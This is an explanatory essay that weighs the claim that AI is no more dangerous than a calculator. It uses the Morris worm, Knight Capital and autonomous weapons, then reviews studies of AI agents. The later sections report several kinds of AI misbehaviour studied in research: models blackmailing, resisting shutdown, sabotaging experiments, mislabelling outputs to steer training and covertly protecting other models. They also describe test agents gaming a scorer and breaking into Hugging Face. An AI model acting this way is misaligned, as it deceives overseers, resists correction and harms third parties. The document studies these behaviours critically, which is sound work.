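The GAO (1989) found that many sites reported the worm within an hour of its appearance. By early the next morning it had reached thousands of computers, including some at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory and NASA. It reportedly infected up to an estimated 6,000 of the more than 60,000 computers on the internet. The appeals court put the cost of dealing with it at $200 to more than $53,000 per site. The worm apparently did no permanent damage, but the GAO thought that with a few changes it could have caused widespread damage or exposed private information.

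University experts cleared the worm from most sites in two days, although Spafford wrote in *The Internet Worm Incident* that the disruption lasted many days. They could not work faster partly because no organisation was responsible for the internet as a whole, and sites had trouble passing on warnings, coordinating their response and distributing repairs. Once Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the clogged network delayed it until it was too late to help.

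### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its automatic order router spent about 45 minutes making trades that nobody had asked for. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened that morning. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

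The router filled a customer's order by sending smaller orders to the market. Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router buys them 100 at a time. A counter adds up the purchases, and the router stops after the tenth.

Knight stopped using one of the router's old routines, called Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to start. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the code, and nobody checked his work.

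When the market opened, the setting activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. With no counter to stop it, Power Peg kept buying shares, a hundred at a time, after the customers' orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but it did not send that information to the router.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of stock it had sold but did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

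Between about 8 a.m. and the start of trading at 9:30, Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". These e-mails were an early warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once the market opened, senior staff could see huge positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Nothing connected that limit to the router, and because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

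Knight also had no procedure for halting the router. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and Power Peg then started on those too. Wiener's warning that an off switch is little help to someone who does not know when to use it fits this case. The technology for a better switch existed, since Knight already had an automatic cut-off for some of one trading group's strategies.

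### How governments and the Red Cross define autonomous weapons

The makers of autonomous weapons intend them to destroy things, whereas Morris and Knight did not intend the damage their programs did. These weapons therefore show more directly whether people regard a will as part of what makes a machine dangerous.

Under the US Department of Defense's policy, Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The current version, issued in January 2023, replaced the 2012 version's "human operator" with "operator", but it still defines an operator as a person (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

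In a 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes autonomous weapons as ones that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". After a person activates the weapon, it strikes by itself when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, such as the shape or heat of a vehicle. The ICRC stresses that the user does not choose the particular target, or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

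The two definitions are similar, and neither requires a will, intelligence or even a computer that learns. They differ mainly on borderline cases. The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because a mine goes off when its sensor detects a weight or a vehicle, but the directive excludes them. The directive also exempts cyber weapons from its special review, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes, so a military version of Morris's worm would not need that review.

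The word "can" makes the American definition somewhat hard to apply, because many weapons could do more than their users allow. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an American drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each attack. If that approval makes the drone semi-autonomous, an army could make it autonomous by dropping the requirement, without changing the machine.

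Some weapons need very little computing to count as autonomous. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, could detect enemy radar transmitters and attack them. According to Just Security, it is arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. The more recent V2U, a Russian drone, can reportedly find and attack targets with no radio link to an operator. The evidence about its use comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which is well placed to examine wreckage but belongs to one side in the war.

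### The talks in Geneva

The American directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase the United States has deliberately left vague. According to Horowitz (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, American policy does not require a person to approve each attack (a "human in the loop"), although many people believe it does.

The Pentagon may soon want to go further. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, says an April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine states that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing the present and the doctrine is about the future. But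 the doctrine treats speed as a reason to take people out of the loop, while Wiener considered it a reason for caution.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though the general laws of war apply to them. Countries have discussed new rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a final report with elements for a possible agreement, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The experts did not decide whether such an agreement should be legally binding.

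The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to take this further. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. The meeting ended early the next morning with a weaker result. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) describes it as an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a few states can block a proposal that the rest support.

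### Why a calculator is safer

A pressure mine does less computing than a pocket calculator but is far more dangerous, so neither intelligence nor will can explain the difference in danger. Five other properties separate the calculator from the machines in these cases.

| | Calculator | Morris worm | Knight's router | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on the world | None, it shows a number | Used up other people's computers | Bought and sold shares | Destroys things and kills people |
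| Speed | Instant, but one sum at a time | Thousands of computers overnight | About 1,500 trades a second | Sometimes seconds from detection to strike |
| Scale | One user | Up to 6,000 computers | 154 stocks | One target or many, depending on numbers |
| Copies itself | No | Yes | No | No |
| Person between output and action | Yes | No | No | No |

Several of these properties multiply one another. For a program that repeats a harmful action at a steady rate,

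damage = harm per action × actions per minute × minutes until someone stops it

Knight's router made about 89,000 trades a minute for 45 minutes, and Knight lost about $115 per trade on average. A clerk who made one such mistake a minute for the same time would have lost about $5,000. If Knight had stopped the router after one minute, it would have lost about $10 million at the same rate. This is a rough estimate, because the losses came from unwinding the positions, and smaller positions would have been easier to unwind.

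Delay does even more harm when a program copies itself. Suppose each copy of a worm infects one new computer every 15 minutes. One copy becomes 4,096 in three hours. Half of those appear in the last 15 minutes, so responding 15 minutes sooner would halve the number of infected computers. By comparison, stopping a program like Knight's 15 minutes sooner would prevent only a third of its 45 minutes of trading. A weapon can kill with a single action, so even a very quick response may come too late.

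Calculators are probably safe mainly because a person reads the result before acting on it. If a nurse presses a wrong key and the display shows a dose of 500 millilitres instead of 50, she may notice before giving it to the patient. A calculator wired directly to an infusion pump would remove that chance and would be dangerous, even though it worked the same way inside. The claim that AI systems are no more dangerous than calculators assumes a calculator whose output somebody reads before acting.

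A person in that position helps only if she has the time and information to disagree. Prompt Media describes the worry that military operators may come to approve a computer's recommendations automatically. It mentions Lavender and The Gospel, systems that journalists say the Israeli army used to draw up lists of suspected targets in Gaza. People still decide on the attacks, so these are not autonomous weapons. But if a person approves every name without checking, the effect is much the same as if no person were involved.

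### Accidents, misuse and responsibility

A defender of the calculator comparison can reply that Morris's worm was misuse or a reckless experiment, Knight's losses were an accident, and autonomous weapons are tools of the armies that launch them. On this view, people caused the harm in each case and should answer for it. Samuel would have agreed, since he complained that Wiener's admirers blamed computers for human failings.

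Courts and regulators also mostly held people and firms responsible, rather than the software. In 1989 the GAO noted that the main US computer-crime law had not yet been tried against a virus, but in 1990 a jury convicted Morris under it. He received probation, community service and a fine. SEC (2013) blamed Knight for poor controls and announced that the firm would pay $12 million in the first case under the agency's market access rule. The United Nations holds that nobody can transfer responsibility for an attack to a machine.

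Responsibility may be harder to assign in war. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the drones search the area and attack unlawfully. It is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is to blame. This uncertainty is a reason to write better rules, but it doesn't suggest that the drones are responsible.

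Knowing who is to blame does not make a machine safe. Morris was convicted more than a year after the worm, and Knight's penalty was about a fortieth of what the firm had already lost. Punishing people may make others more careful, but Knight already had strong financial reasons to be careful. A buyer choosing between a calculator and an automatic trading system would want to know how much money each could lose in 45 minutes, regardless of who was legally liable.

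These machines caused harm without having a will, so AI's lack of a will doesn't show that it is no more dangerous than a calculator. This leaves a narrower claim, that a machine without purposes of its own won't decide to harm anyone and that people remain answerable for what it does. Etzioni could accept this without changing his view much, since he already feared computer viruses and weapons that launch themselves.

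The defender is also right that neither the worm nor the router changed its behaviour to get around the people trying to stop it. The worm's one-in-seven rule did make it harder to block, but Morris had thought of the trick and written the rule in advance. Both programs would fail the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, and neither is much evidence that a machine would disable its off switch, as Russell's coffee robot does. People could fix the fault once they understood it, but that helps little if they cannot find the machine or reach it in time. Landmines don't resist anyone either, yet mines from wars that ended decades ago still kill people.

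## Experiments on language-model agents with no task or with conflicting goals

Etzioni likened the fear of AI to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, came close to testing this when he left language-model agents running without a task and recorded what they did (*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, 2025).

### Eighteen runs without a task

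Szeider tested six models, two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI, and ran each three times for ten cycles per run. Whenever the model finished a response, the software started it again with its earlier messages and a note it had written to itself. The model could save notes to memory and send messages to a human operator, who gave short answers. It could not run programs or act on anything outside the experiment.

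Every agent found something to do, and Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns.

| Pattern | Runs | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a project | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) | Designing a search algorithm based on ants |
| Experimenting on itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) | Predicting its own next action |
| Philosophising about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) | Asking what makes it the same agent from one cycle to the next |

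In the ant project, the agent started from algorithms that imitate how ants mark good routes with scent. It proposed a second scent to mark bad routes, worked out equations for it and wrote a simulation it could not run. It went through the code step by step and found four bugs. In one of the Gemini runs, the agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by sending the operator a message. It read its notes instead, and recorded that the prediction had failed.

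Nobody had mentioned ants, so in one sense the agent had started a task of its own, which a calculator doesn't do. But the set-up strongly encouraged this. The software restarted the model after every response. The instructions said that it had no task and could do what it wanted, but also that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and "must proactively choose what to explore". An agent that wrote "nothing to report" ten times would have been disobeying. Exploration was in effect the task, much as it was for Voyager in Minecraft. The operator also had some influence, telling the Gemini agent, when it asked about its purpose, that the experiment was about what emerges when an agent is free to investigate. A prompt that also allowed the agents to do nothing would have been a better test.

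Still, Szeider's agents produced plans that built on one another for ten cycles, whereas a calculator with its equals key taped down would just repeat the same operation. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), a paper on another agent that sets its own tasks, says cautiously of such systems that "it appears they are choosing their own goals".

The pattern depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 took up projects in all six of their runs, and Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in all three of its runs. Szeider thinks this probably reflects their training. He also set the randomness of most models' word choices very low, which would make repeated runs more alike, although Grok 4 produced all three patterns with its randomness set to zero. It is hard to draw firmer conclusions from three runs per model.

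None of the agents asked for greater capabilities or tried to keep running after the session ended. This is some evidence against the idea that an idle AI system will start to seek power, since the agents could at least have asked the operator. However, ten cycles is a short time, and nobody threatened or obstructed them.

Several agents wrote about their feelings, such as a "sense of accomplishment". Szeider had each model rate all 18 histories on a ten-point scale of conscious experience, and the same history could get a 1 from one model and a 9 from another. The agents' descriptions of their feelings therefore reveal very little about whether they have conscious experience.

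### Blackmail in Anthropic's 2025 study

Szeider's agents had no reason to hurt anyone, but in June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what agents do when something obstructs their goals. According to The Decoder, the models worked as email agents in a simulated company, with access to sensitive data and no human checking their messages. In some versions the company's plans conflicted with the agent's assigned goal, in some the company planned to replace the agent, and in some both were true.

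In the best-known scenario, the agent read emails revealing that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an extramarital affair. Fortune (2025) reported that an earlier version of the test left the model only two real options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail, and that the researchers encouraged it to consider the long-term consequences of its response.

Anthropic tested 16 models. In a chart that Willison reproduces, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic also found that some models acted harmfully when they faced only a conflict of goals or only the threat of replacement, but they almost never did when they faced neither.

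That comparison is more informative than the 96%. Blackmail became less common when the pressures were removed, which suggests that it was a response to them and not just random bad behaviour. The 96% is a poor guide to how often an agent would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office, because it was measured where blackmail was nearly the only alternative to giving up. In an ordinary office, the agent could write to the manager's boss or carry on with its work. Nobody had told the agents to threaten anyone, but the researchers had put the secret where the agents would find it, so working out how to use it took little ingenuity.

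Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has made substantial progress against the original blackmail behaviour. Outside researchers who reran the blackmail scenario also found rates near zero for the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models, but high rates for several DeepSeek models. The improvement is hard to interpret because the scenario is now well known, and some models write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. A model that behaves well because it identifies the scenario as a test might behave differently elsewhere.

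### Sabotage and false labels in 2026

Lynch and colleagues therefore looked for failures in new simulated workplaces. In one, an agent worked on a fictional research project at an AI company. The project's next experiment was meant to remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The agent had objected, but the project leader had overruled it.

Each of 12 models went through this scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment without permission in 19 runs and concealed it in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined. Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment in 13 of its 20 runs but told the team.

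With only 20 runs, Gemini's true rate of secret interference in this scenario could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. Lynch and colleagues warn that they were deliberately searching for failures and had refined the scenario on particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of the 20 runs, that model's output also included a remark that it might be in a test. When each run began, the simulated company's records already contained objections attributed to the agent, so the sabotage is weak evidence that Gemini would have objected on its own.

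Another of their experiments avoids most of this difficulty. Companies often use one language model to label another's outputs, and the labels may then serve as training data. Lynch and colleagues gave models records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, such as one to help maintain a mass surveillance system. The models had to label whether Claude had followed its instructions, and the correct label was "non-compliant".

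The researchers kept the records the same but changed how they said the labels would be used. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases when told that records labelled "non-compliant" would train future models not to behave that way, and in 16.7% when told this about records labelled "compliant" instead. The rate for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. In their written reasoning, some models acknowledged that Sonnet had refused but objected to teaching future models to obey such requests.

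Unlike a calculator, these models came close to passing Kenton and colleagues' causal test, because they changed their answers based on what they had read about the consequences. Nobody had asked them to protect the refusals, so that aim must have come from their training.

Models from other companies gave wrong labels in only 1.1% to 14.4% of cases when told that correct labels would discourage refusals. This doesn't show that they are more reliable in general, because the researchers picked records about values that Claude models tend to defend. With a stricter definition of "non-compliant", Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7%, largely because the model declined to label about three quarters of cases. Declining is far less of a problem, since the people running the system can see it. But when Lynch and colleagues added an official option to decline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the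 wrong label in 26.7% of cases.

Agents also caused trouble by obeying. In a third scenario, the founder of a failing company asked an agent to help hide from investors a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. The agents that altered the records were acting on human direction, as machines do according to the calculator claim.

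### Shutdown: self-preservation or an unclear instruction

In some experiments, models have interfered with their own shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials, despite explicit instructions not to. The rates varied widely between models and with the wording of the instructions.

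Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, did this work, and the early results led to a dispute in 2025. Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused by their instructions and had no drive to survive. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes their test of this idea on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar set-up. The agent had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, it received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. It could finish the work or accept the shutdown, and its original instructions did not specify which took priority.

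The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted how often the agent accepted the shutdown at once.

| What the researchers told the agent | Accepted at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown matters more than the problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after it has finished the problems | 100% |

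The 7% looks worse than it is because the researchers counted any other action as a failure, including trying to submit the answers early. The 100% figures are impressive, but they don't rule out failures. A failure that never occurs in 1,000 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 3 in 1,000. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also accepted the shutdown in all 500 of their runs each when the instructions were clear.

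Google DeepMind concluded that this set-up provides little evidence of self-preservation but does not rule it out. Its researchers saw the danger as accidental harm, which neither the user nor the model intends.

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, with less success. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade told the models in one version that allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Most models then resisted less, but Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade thought that neither survival behaviour nor unclear instructions could fully explain the results. The Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own set-up, found that it worked less well than theirs, and took this as further evidence that small changes in wording matter. Sensitivity to wording may explain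 Gemini's behaviour, but they did not test Grok 4, and Palisade's instruction seems clear.

Readers of the Google DeepMind report pointed out that an agent could resist shutdown just to finish the maths problems, without being confused or valuing its own survival. This is the argument of the coffee-fetching robot, and it fits the results well. Whenever Gemini failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete its task or save its progress. It always complied once it had finished the problems, as LeCun expected the robot to do after delivering the coffee. Clear instructions worked because Gemini gave more weight to following them than to finishing.

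Neel Nanda, who leads the team at Google DeepMind, accepts that this narrow sort of reasoning took place but denies that it shows a general tendency to stay switched on, whatever the task. His critics reply that this narrow reasoning is all they ever expected, since a goal that is useful for nearly every task will appear in nearly every task. The two sides disagree mostly about the future. If training on long tasks strengthens the tendency to finish them, an instruction may no longer override it. The Google DeepMind researchers themselves acknowledge that nobody can write such an instruction in advance for every conflict.

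### Attempts to remove the ambiguity

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tried a test in which the model has no unfinished task. They asked 23 models whether a company should replace its AI system with one that scored slightly better on benchmarks. Each model saw the same figures twice, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of its proposed replacement. A model that judges only by the figures should give the same advice both times. The self-preservation rate is

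number of scenarios where it favours itself in both roles ÷ total number of scenarios

Thirteen of the models scored above 40%. The highest rate was 77.7%, for a version of Grok 4, and the lowest was 3.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A biased model would warn about the costs of switching when it was the current system, but call the same costs negligible when it was the replacement. A model that answered at random would score 25%, but it would also vote against itself in 25% of scenarios, which the tested models hardly ever did. Letting a model reason at length before it answered usually lowered its rate. One small model's rate rose from 41.6% to 85.6% when its reasoning was switched off.

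"Self-preservation" may be the wrong name for this behavior, because the same model argued for whichever side it was assigned, and a replacement that nobody has installed yet has nothing to preserve. The behavior would still be a good reason not to let an AI system decide whether it should be replaced.

Models may also protect one another. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports on experiments by computer scientists in California. They asked seven models to do jobs, such as grading another model's work, that would get the other model shut down if done properly. All seven tried to prevent the shutdown at significant rates, most of them covertly. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and said the other model deserved an appeal.

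The coffee robot argument doesn't explain this very well, because a model can usually finish its grading whether or not the other model survives. Dawn Song, who led the research, says her team doesn't know the reason. Possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training text and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training. Bengio suggests that models imitate human self-preservation, and they might also imitate loyalty to colleagues, since people write a lot about it.

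Other researchers have found much lower rates in more realistic conditions. Elstner summarises a study in which agents in four such settings had a chance to preserve themselves or gain resources. They almost never took it, and the highest rate was 3%, for one model in one setting. Adding instructions that urged the agent to pursue its goals could produce high rates, but instructions taken from commercial products rarely did. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026), at Google DeepMind, found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs, often through what they call "overeagerness". When they made the simulations more realistic and removed hints that invited misbehaviour, sabotage fell close to zero. A low rate is reassuring about a single task, but a company whose agents carried out a million tasks a month would still see 1,000 failures a month at a rate of one in a thousand.

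### The comparison with ape language

Many of these studies claim to find "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. All twelve critics were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and stress that they take the risk seriously.

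Ape language research began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But her trainers had raised her like a child and collected impressive examples without checking how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee called Nim, but when he went through hours of video, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was mostly a repeated request for an orange.

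Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming. They say it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. For example, Harari tells a story about GPT-4 hiring a human, but they point out that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing. One study counted a model as "hacking" a chess game if it made an unexpected move, although the move might just have been a bad one.

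They object to the blackmail scenario because it closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They argue that it shows models can produce blackmail, but not how inclined models are to do so. They suggest repeating the shutdown experiment with a harmless story, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. The model might waver between the two, but people would not see that as a threat to humanity.

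The dessert comparison works for a model that merely has two conflicting instructions, but it leaves out the consequences. Interfering with a shutdown might stop people from correcting the model, whereas recommending the wrong dessert doesn't.

Defenders of the studies accept much of the criticism, especially that experiments need controls to measure how likely a behaviour is. But they say some experiments aim only to show that a behaviour is possible. If a company claims that its model always behaves safely, a single counterexample refutes the claim, however contrived the scenario. They add that Anthropic openly said its blackmail scenario was unrealistic. This is a good defence of the study, but not of the headlines that presented 96% as a fact about how Claude behaves.

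The two sides disagree more deeply about words such as "wants" and "pretends". Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, who may play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone offstage. The defenders reply that users always meet a chatbot in some role, usually a helpful assistant, so the role's aims are what matter. The defenders seem right about safety because, unlike an actor on stage, an agent with access to a real email account sends real emails when it plays a blackmailer.

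Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, describes a more general mistake he calls the mimicry trap. People who assume that something cannot be intelligent tend to dismiss its intelligent behaviour as imitation. Eighteenth-century readers did this to the poet Phillis Wheatley, and he thinks people now do it to animals and language models. Summerfield and colleagues mostly avoid the trap because they name rival explanations that an experiment could rule out.

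Some later work has addressed their complaints. They noted that, as far as they could see, none of the main studies had been formally peer reviewed, but the Palisade study has since appeared in a journal. The Google DeepMind and labelling experiments both changed one condition at a time. There is still no clear theory of what would count as scheming.

### Where the agents' goals came from

These agents had considerable autonomy in choosing their means. Nobody chose the ant project for o3 or told Gemini 3.1 Pro how to interfere with the experiment. Even the Google DeepMind researchers, who doubt that models value survival, describe agents that looked for ways around an obstacle nobody had taught them to handle.

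The evidence for autonomy of ends is much weaker. Szeider's agents chose their topics, but his instructions told them to explore. In the blackmail and shutdown experiments, the researchers supplied both the goal and the obstacle. The saboteur in the simulated AI company inherited its objections. The Claude models that gave false labels are the best candidates, because they pursued an aim that was not part of the task and conflicted with it. But they didn't form that aim for themselves in Totschnig's sense. It presumably came from Anthropic's training, which is meant to make Claude refuse seriously harmful requests. None of these experiments was designed to test whether a model could reconsider such an aim and replace it.

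Samuel would have said, with some justification, that Anthropic gave Claude the aim. But the false labels went against another of Anthropic's instructions, in the document that sets out how Claude should behave, not to influence the training of models without permission. Someone relying on the labels would have been misled by a machine that was not following her directions and was only partly following Anthropic's. In the simulations this spoiled some data, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were attacking a real company.

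## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and the datasets they use to train and test them. On 16 July 2026 the company announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, though staff did not yet know which model it used. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, such as access keys. Staff found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that the public downloads, and they reported the incident to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test.

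Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report, and the other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI analysing the agents' messages and transcripts.

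### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to use a known flaw in a target program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Under the instructions, agents could use no other method and would fail if they did. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. It ran tens of thousands of agents, some of them for days, and meant to keep them apart from one another and from the open internet.

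ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks have no solution, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Stuck agents looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a shared system. Of the tasks mentioned in these notes, 93% were among the 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be mentioned as one that some model had solved.

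About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Between 11 and 13 July, roughly 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face's systems and copy private data and code. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage reporting that Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the intruders' actions. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, though with the filters on.

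### What the agents were looking for

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they did not need to steal the answers. They held back from using this method because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had got the flag by a forbidden route. They hoped that records of other test runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show them how the scorer worked and so how to fool it. Wijk and colleagues judge that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

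The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have handed in the flags and received full marks without attacking anyone. There was no intended route, so the rule against shortcuts could not make them take it, but the rule did give them a reason to disguise a shortcut. Similarly, a coffee robot that loses points for touching its off switch may instead lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch.

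To study motives more systematically, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the transcripts of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. A transcript could show several reasons for joining.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other agents' work | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
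| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for around 60 of them, and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30.

OpenAI emphasises the solutions instead, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Of the 100 agents, 97 showed one motive and 89 the other, so at least 86 showed both. A record of someone else's attempt might contain an answer and also show how the attempt was scored, and Wijk and colleagues found the two aims hard to separate.

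The agents' behaviour before the attack is also consistent with an interest in the scorer. By 10 July most messages on the board were about ways to trick the scorer. One agent, which had given others hundreds of assignments, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the machines that ran the test. It seemed to lose interest when the others found no connection, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. Many agents had no clear plan. One of them, which became a leading coordinator of the attack, wrote that even if every earlier attempt had failed, the logs "could have novel exploration".

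### The limits of this evidence

The figures in the table are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol did the classifying, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check its work carefully. They could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. Some of the attackers also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

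Most of the evidence about the agents' motives comes from what they wrote before acting, which may not be what produced their actions. But they wrote openly about cheating, so they do not seem to have used these notes to look innocent. However, in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked the record of a command. In every such case that Wijk and colleagues found, the agent did this as a small test. The agents' notes were almost always about fooling automatic checks, and very rarely about fooling people.

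OpenAI also asked the outside investigators to look only at events from 26 June to 13 July, so they did not cover the earlier message boards in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

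### Whether the aim was the agents' own

OpenAI gave the agents the aim of solving a task by a particular route. The agents pursued the slightly different aim of getting a passing score by any route that worked. OpenAI attributes this to their training, which had rewarded it.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Another agent had to publish a post that showed a particular update time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this sort of probing had become more common as training went on.

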